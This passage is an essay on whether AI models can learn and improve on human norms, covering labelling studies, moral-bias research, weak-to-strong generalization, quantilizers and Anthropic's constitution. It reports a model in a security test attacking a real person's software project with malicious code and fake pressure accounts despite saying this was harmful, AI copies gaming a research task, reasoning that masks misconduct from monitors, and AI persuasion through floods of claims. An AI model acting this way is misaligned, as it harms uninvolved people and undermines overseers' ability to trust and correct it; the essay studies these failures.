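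The researchers wrote four simple codes, for clothing in an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts and recruited online workers to label them. Some workers did not see the code and answered only whether each feature was present. If a worker reported any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that worker. Other workers saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their verdict. Twenty workers labelled each item in each condition.

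The workers who judged only facts produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meal pictures, and to 63% of those on which people disagreed most about the facts.

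The way the researchers combined the answers could explain some of the difference. If workers mistakenly report each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, they will report at least one of three absent features 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time. But this cannot explain all of it, because workers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The difference also persisted when the researchers told the workers who judged facts what the labels were for, such as deciding whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting".

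Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could harm somebody. A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a worker thinks that a dog is large with probability *p*, that a false accusation has a cost of *a*, and that missing a real violation has a cost of *b*. Accusing the owner has the lower expected cost only if

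p > a / (a + b).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is natural for a question about facts. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds. A worker who is 60% sure that the dog is large will then call it large but will not say that it breaks the rule, and these two answers are consistent.

The difference carried over to AI models. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts on new items and falsely reported violations more often. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding noise to 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

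For this test, the researchers treated people's direct verdicts as the correct answers. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether to establish the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. The stricter model may be better if the aim is to apply a code exactly as written. But if giving people the benefit of the doubt is part of the norm, that model has learned only the code's wording. A driving system that had memorised the traffic laws would differ in the same way from a police officer who gives only a warning for a very slow rolling stop. The researchers recommend collecting verdicts under carefully chosen conditions that reduce bias, which costs more than reusing existing labels.

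### Making a norm guide action

People can know a norm and still break it. An employee who apologises for being late, for example, knows they should have been on time. A model trained to predict people will represent both the norm and the usual breach, and by default it will produce the breach as often as people do. The third premise is that further training can change this.

Python programmers have an official style guide, PEP 8, but much published Python code breaks it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained language models on such code, marking each part to show whether it followed the guide. They then asked the models for code with the "good" mark. They did the same for text containing insults and text containing personal details. Across these tasks, the method reduced unwanted content up to tenfold without removing the bad examples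 from the training data. Physical Intelligence used the same idea when it labelled its robots' better actions.

This is good evidence for the third premise when a program can check the norm. Software can detect most breaches of PEP 8 and some insults. For most moral norms, people or another model would have to supply the marks, and both make errors.

Economic games provide evidence about fairness and cooperation. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of two early versions of ChatGPT in several classic games with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Where the chatbots' choices differed from typical human ones, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. Mei and colleagues estimated that the chatbots acted as if maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs.

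The prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

| | Own payoff if you cooperate | Own payoff if you defect | Average payoff if you cooperate | Average payoff if you defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Partner defects | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

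Whatever the partner does, someone who cares only about their own payoff will defect, and someone who cares about the average payoff will cooperate. Many people would say that cooperating is the decent choice, so the chatbots may have followed people's norms more closely than people do. But a chatbot gives up nothing by being generous, because it cannot spend the money. The result is better evidence that the chatbots had learned what people approve of than that they would act on it when something was at stake. The chatbots' choices also changed when the researchers described the same game differently, which should not happen if they held firmly to a norm of fairness.

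The results are less favourable for moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares chatbots' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first study, which used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, as in the economic games. But when breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

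A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no", another bias that people did not share. If someone asks whether to report a colleague who is cheating, a model may answer no. If the person asks instead whether to keep quiet, the model may answer no again, which reverses its advice. Researchers therefore have to ask both questions. A model that recommends action 30% of the time when "yes" means acting and 70% of the time when "yes" means doing nothing has no preference for inaction, but someone who asked only the first question would conclude that it did. Cheung and colleagues found both biases, so a tendency to answer "no" does not fully explain the preference for inaction.

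Omission bias may not always be a mistake. Many people, including many moral philosophers, think causing harm is worse than allowing it. By their standard, a model that is more reluctant than most people to cause harm might be applying a sound principle more consistently. But answering "no" to both versions of a question is a fault by any moral standard.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and found that the biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers use this training to try to make the model follow norms. 404 Media quotes their warning that the intuitions of ordinary people and of the researchers who develop these models "can be a bad guide to moral AI". As with flattery, a slight preference among raters for cautious advice could have produced a model that nearly always advises caution, but the study does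 not establish that it did.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found a similar pattern in older models, which had to decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but were more uncompromising. This is to be expected of any system that usually gives its most probable answer. If 80% of people would save the larger group, such a system will save it almost every time. This is an improvement if the other 20% are making mistakes, but not if they have a reasonable objection.

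Small details can change the results of these studies. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies in exactly the words that people had seen. The models sometimes declined to answer, and the researchers then told them to choose an option. Using the same words makes the comparison fairer in one way, but people may not react to the labels as models do, and an answer given only under pressure may differ from the advice the model would give a user.

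Other results from 2026 make it harder to say what would count as an improvement. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. A model could therefore avoid a well-known bias because many texts explain it, but still choose badly when the same problem appears in a less familiar form.

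People's agreement with a model is also weak evidence that it has come closer to the norms they would endorse after careful thought, because framing and assumed authorship can change that agreement. *A moral Turing test*, also from 2026, found that a scenario's framing shifted models' moral judgements much as it shifts people's. Participants often could not tell which justifications came from a model. They agreed more with a justification when they believed that a person had written it, whoever the real author was, although in complex scenarios they tended to prefer the models' judgements.

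### Which norms to aim for

The philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how people can improve their norms by careful thought. They start with their considered judgements, which exclude any they made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain from the answer. Then they look for principles that explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until their principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

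This is a natural remedy for principles that people apply inconsistently, and part of it could also help with unrecognised wrongs. A slaveholder who judged slavery acceptable stood to gain from that judgement, so Rawls's method would discard it. A learner could similarly give less weight to moral claims that benefit the people who make them, without knowing beforehand which claims were true. But many people who owned no slaves also accepted slavery, and Rawls's method might keep their judgements. Someone who is confident in bad judgements can reason from them to a consistent set of bad principles, as Stephens did.

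*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to automate some of this reasoning. A program could start from a set of human judgements, work out which further judgements follow from them, and produce consistent arguments on which to train a language model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that models could learn to reason reliably about norms just by imitating people. Models have since become far better at long arguments, and one helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. But no program can check a moral argument the way Lean checks a proof. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that one set of starting judgements may support several defensible conclusions, and advise keeping all of them.

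Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, aims further beyond people's present views. An AI system would try to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky proposed this partly to leave room for moral growth, so that the system would not lock in the values of its own time.

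Applied to a slaveholding society, the proposal would correct support for slavery that rested on false beliefs, such as the belief that enslaved people were content. It is less clear that it would correct support that rested on self-interest, because a slaveholder who knew more might still want the money. It would also take account of what the enslaved people wanted, which ordinary politics did not. The main difficulty is that nobody has observed what a population would want if it knew everything relevant. Courts also cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but those defendants can be compared with similar ones who were released, and no similar cases exist here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that it is far from clear how to put such abstract ideals into practice.

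They propose something narrower, that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences or represent everything that people value. A program that marks homework would follow the norms of good marking. A good general-purpose assistant, in their view, would not assume that it knows what someone wants. It would help people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and it would respect their values while allowing these to change. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse a request to harm someone.

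In their view, developers already do something like this, though they call it learning preferences. When raters compare a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they judge how well each answer meets a standard, not which one they would enjoy more, so their choices are evidence about that standard. This fits the idea that people can describe a better assistant than they would be themselves. A rater who is often impatient with colleagues can still recognise and prefer a patient answer.

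A standard for a role is easier to specify than a complete morality, and people with different values may be able to agree on it. But somebody has to decide the standard, and raters can share a blind spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters do not notice certain forms of discrimination, systems trained on their pooled judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. In some cases those people could have a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers could reasonably refuse.

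These measures depend on identifying the people affected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards. Enslaved people would never have agreed to a standard for a good overseer, but a slaveholding society would not have invited them to the negotiation. A system trained on that society's texts would have little basis for including them.

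## When a system that surpasses its data keeps the intended values

To behave better than the people in its data, a system sometimes has to do what few or none of them would have done. A system that has gone wrong also does things people wouldn't, so it can be hard to tell improvement from failure. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. One commentator thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and Go experts came to admire the move. In July 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Few human testers would have done that either, but it was plainly a failure.

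In Go, the result of the game gives some evidence of whether an odd move was good. Where no such result exists, people can apply four tests to a departure from the data:

1. The errors that the system removed were errors by the demonstrators' own lights.
2. The system recovered the standard that the demonstrators were trying to meet, and did not replace it with another.
3. The system stays in the kinds of situation where people have checked that it meets the standard.
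4. People can examine the departure and contest it.

None of the four asks how skilled the system is, because skill can serve any aim.

### Better persuaders, for any cause

Persuasion is a clear example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders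 had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The AI systems also raised more money than professional canvassers did. After talking to an AI system, people gave a charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than they otherwise would have, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI systems' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the next five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

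The AI systems seem to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely tell when claims were inaccurate, as their sense that a partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

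The AI systems were therefore better than champions at changing minds, but this does not show that people's new opinions were better than their old ones. The systems argued for whatever position the researchers assigned, and the same skill would be equally useful to a swindler and a charity.

### Errors by the demonstrators' own lights

A chess player who is shown a blunder usually agrees that it was one. Mistakes are harder to identify when a librarian waives one overdue fine in ten. A system that always takes the librarian's most common action will never waive a fine. If the librarian says the waivers were careless, the system has improved on the librarian by removing random errors. But if the librarian waived fines for people who had been in hospital, which the library does not record, the system has removed an intended kindness. The records are the same in both cases, so someone has to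 ask the librarian why they waived the fines.

Asking the demonstrators does not protect other people the system affects. The debaters would probably have been glad to make 37 claims per conversation, so in their view the AI systems overcame a real limitation, but a listener who wants the truth may disagree.

The test can also reject a real improvement. Most slaveholders would not have agreed that keeping slaves was a mistake, although Frederick Douglass could show that it violated principles they professed. A departure that demonstrators would reject may still be right, but it needs some other justification, and the people it affects are an obvious source of one.

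### Learning the concept or learning the labeller

A system recovers a standard if it learns what people were trying to judge, and replaces it if it learns something else that fits the training data equally well, such as what the data's labellers would say.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the difference with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People see the vault only through a camera, and a thief might fool them by tampering with it. The system may be able to predict what such a thief would do to the diamond, so its developers want it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people have labelled. At least two ways of answering fit this training:

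- A direct translator reports what the system's own model of the vault implies.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that answer.

A human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give, and a translator, which reports what the system knows, agree whenever people judge correctly. They differ when people are fooled, for example by a thief who has tampered with a security camera, which is when a true answer is most useful. Training may even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990. Discarding the mislabelled cases would make the two score equally, so training would still not favour the translator.

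The human simulator is a natural alternative to telling the truth, because a model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people would say. Kripke's "quus", by contrast, was an artificial alternative to addition.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a system far more capable than they are, because the researchers would need to know the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

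1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

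If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between them. A student that only imitates its supervisor recovers none of it. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the most successful change |
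|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80%, after rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, after training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Higher, but still far from the ceiling |

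Student models almost always outperformed the supervisors whose labels they learned from, so a system trained on flawed labels doesn't necessarily reproduce every flaw. However, the result was weakest on the task closest to learning what people want from an AI system.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, but Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they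 had more capacity to learn them.

The reward for confidence encourages the student to keep its own predictions when they contradict the labels. It worked mainly by making students copy fewer of the labels' mistakes. It can help only if the student's predictions are closer to the truth than the labels are. On some tasks, it had little effect or made results worse.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too easy. A large model may have learned little about a small model's particular errors, whereas future systems will have learned a lot about people's errors and so could imitate them more readily. The large models were also trained on human text containing good answers to questions like those in the tests, but no such text will exist for questions that people cannot answer.

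Later theoretical work also finds that the labels limit the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the weak model must generalise well and that the student should not train on the weak model's labels for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its teacher by being wrong.

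### When something else is easier to find than the truth

Another approach, unsupervised elicitation, avoids the labeller by using no labels. It searches for a way of sorting statements that is consistent according to the model, in the hope that this will separate true statements from false ones. The method can only find distinctions that are already salient to the model. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the preferred poems were those that mentioned the sun. The model was given no information about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

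An unwanted distinction may also stand out more than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave several methods pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In another test, the methods had to judge whether public claims, including those by politicians, were true. Nearly all the methods, including one trained on easy questions with correct labels, produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth.

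The methods were also overconfident about values. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They wanted the methods to give the political claims intermediate scores, but the methods were about as confident about politics as about arithmetic. The study shows that a system can depart from human labels and still replace the truth with something else, such as a political opinion. Developers would probably not notice this on questions where nobody knows the right answer. The study did not test the training methods that Burns and colleagues used, so those may not fail in the same way.

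### Staying where someone has checked

In April 2026, an AI system improved on human work in weak-to-strong training. Two researchers had spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%.

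The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming, which the copies hadn't used to develop it. But when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's usual training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one method with a simple way of scoring, so this doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models. Still, it means the 97% figure is only weak evidence about anything beyond the models and data the copies worked on.

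Some copies also found ways to score well without solving the assigned problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries. The test was whether students can learn from weak teachers, and a copy that ignores the teacher replaces that standard with a different one, even though the student's answers are better.

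A system can also do well throughout training and then pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a program by rewarding it for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran to the end of the level and often left the coin behind.

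Overoptimisation happens because a reward model scores some answers wrongly, but here every reward was correct. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward during training, so nobody could tell from the rewards which of the two the program had learned to pursue. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The researchers could do this because they knew the coin had always been at the end of the level. Outside a simple game, there may be many such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

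### Answers and actions in a security test

Checking a model's stated views on what is right may not reveal what it will do. The July 2026 incident led to a direct test of this. In that incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the task that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

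Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without access to the real internet, starting from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, such a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue the task. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

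As the researchers added information, the model more often answered that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. After about four additions, it gave this answer more than half the time. But it did not attack less often, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with certain wordings of the question. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They suggest training may have carried over differently to direct questions and to long tasks, but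 did not investigate this.

Developers can't establish how a model will act on a long task by asking it questions about right and wrong. They also have to test how it behaves on such tasks, and even then it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Examining and contesting a departure

A departure is easier to trust if people can find out why the system made it, but the system's own explanation may be wrong. In the replays, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. It inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning makes misconduct harder for monitors to catch, because it appears to justify the action. A monitor therefore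 has to check the system's reasons against the facts.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a more reliable test, because the Lean checkers verified every step and the result didn't depend on whether Claude or Alpöge sounded convincing. Few other departures from human behaviour can be checked this way. If a system argues for an unfamiliar tax policy, the people judging it are in the same position as the listeners in the persuasion experiments, who could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

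Because the AI systems in those experiments seem to have persuaded people by the amount they said, people could insist on short arguments and take time to consider them. It is not clear that this would help them judge correctly, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate. Independent fact-checkers, or a second system arguing the other side, might help more.

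People gain little from examining a decision they can't get changed. A defendant who shows that a bail model used the wrong criminal record needs a judge with the power to overrule the model. Yet Angelova and colleagues found that most judges made decisions worse by overruling an algorithm. A court could reduce this harm by requiring judges who overrule an algorithm to name the specific fact it missed or got wrong.

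### The safety argument for pure imitation

All four tests try to establish whether a departure from human behaviour is acceptable. Another option is to keep the system imitating people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had that control. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system to imitate people well.

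Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that predicting people very well requires deciding what to pay attention to. Part of the system might therefore come to pursue accurate prediction as a goal and try to take control of the world to achieve it. They reply that, in this part's experience, its choices would only ever have affected the computation that produces the prediction. The simplest model of its situation would cover only that computation, so it would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. This is plausible if the system prefers simple models, as they assume.

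The online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises further objections. It suggests recording how a group of people respond at a keyboard, training a policy on the records and then running many fast copies of it.

- A neural network might discover planning in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. The author replies that people's recorded behaviour would quickly rule out the idea that they are superhuman planners. This is more convincing for an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis than for a network that learns in stages.
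- A safe imitator has to model people accurately, including quirks that are irrelevant to its work. A system that only pursues a goal can ignore them, so somebody might build a dangerous one of those first. This objection concerns whether imitation could prevent other disasters, and does not show that imitators are unsafe.
- People are not always safe in unusual circumstances, so good copies of them would not be either. Running as thousands of fast copies is itself an unusual circumstance.

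The argument is persuasive for a very accurate imitator, but it covers only extinction. People commit fraud, start wars and abuse power, and an accurate imitator of those people would too. The argument also doesn't apply to most current AI systems, including Mythos 5, because developers train them further to earn rewards.

Every method of surpassing people gives up some of this protection. Even low-temperature sampling does, because it removes rare refusals in the same way that it removes blunders from chess. Suppose a government gives an unlawful order to 100 clerks, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A hundred imitators that sampled their actions independently and in human proportions would preserve that chance, but a hundred copies of a system that always takes the most common action would all obey.

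### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise that improves on people but limits how far it departs from them. It needs an imitator, a way of scoring actions and a number *q* between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the imitator's possible actions by score, keeps the best ones until they make up a share *q* of the imitator's probability, and picks one of these at random, using the imitator's relative probabilities. At *q* = 1 it only imitates, and as *q* approaches 0 it always takes an action with the highest score.

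Suppose an AI trained to imitate accountants proposes ways for a firm to reduce its tax bill, and each proposal is scored by the amount it saves. Half of the proposals save £10,000, 40% save £20,000 and 9.99% save £50,000, all legally. The remaining 0.01% save £1 million through fraud that the scoring does not detect.

| | Saves £50,000 legally | Commits fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 9.99% | 0.01% |
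| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| Always the highest score | 0% | 100% |

At *q* = 0.1, the system nearly always finds the best legal proposal and commits fraud once in 1,000 times. Lowering *q* further only makes fraud more common.

In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the imitator. So for any cost that is never negative, even one that nobody thought to measure,

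expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the imitator.

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the imitator limits only the average divergence, so the probability of a single answer with a very high score can still rise enormously. When a system instead chooses the best of *n* attempts, no answer can become more than *n* times as likely. WebGPT, which chose the best of 64 attempts, could therefore make a rare bad answer at most 64 times as common.

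The guarantee depends on how rarely the imitator proposes harmful actions. If 5% of accountants' proposals were fraudulent and those saved the most money, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would commit fraud half the time. The limit also weakens over successive decisions. Ten decisions at q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as under the imitator. The limit also restricts unusual actions that are good. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, working from an accurate imitator of human Go players, would have played AlphaGo's famous move at most 1% of the time.

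### Seeing further in ethics

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, gives Claude more freedom in moral reasoning than in acting on its conclusions. It says that Claude's ethics should not be limited by Anthropic's mistakes or by those of Claude's time and place. Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions in its ethical thinking, but it should keep a very strong default of acting in conventional ways and respecting values that most people share, such as opposition to lying and exploitation. If its reasoning leads to a serious conflict with those values, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

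In the constitution, Anthropic hopes that where Claude comes to see further than people, it will use "legitimate dialogue and argument" to help them see further too. Anthropic also wants Claude to give priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude can disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Anthropic asks for this because training is still imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without being aware of it.

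This lets people examine and contest the departure. It depends on argument being a good way to find out who is right, which the persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt. The constitution forbids manipulation, but a model might still flood a listener with claims it sincerely believes. The rules also have to guide what a model does on long tasks, and the replays showed that a model's answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of whether they do.

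The constitution accepts that its rules apply even when breaking them would be right. In a slaveholding society, a model that followed them could argue for abolition and refuse to help catch people who had escaped, but it could not lie to its operators about where those people were hiding.
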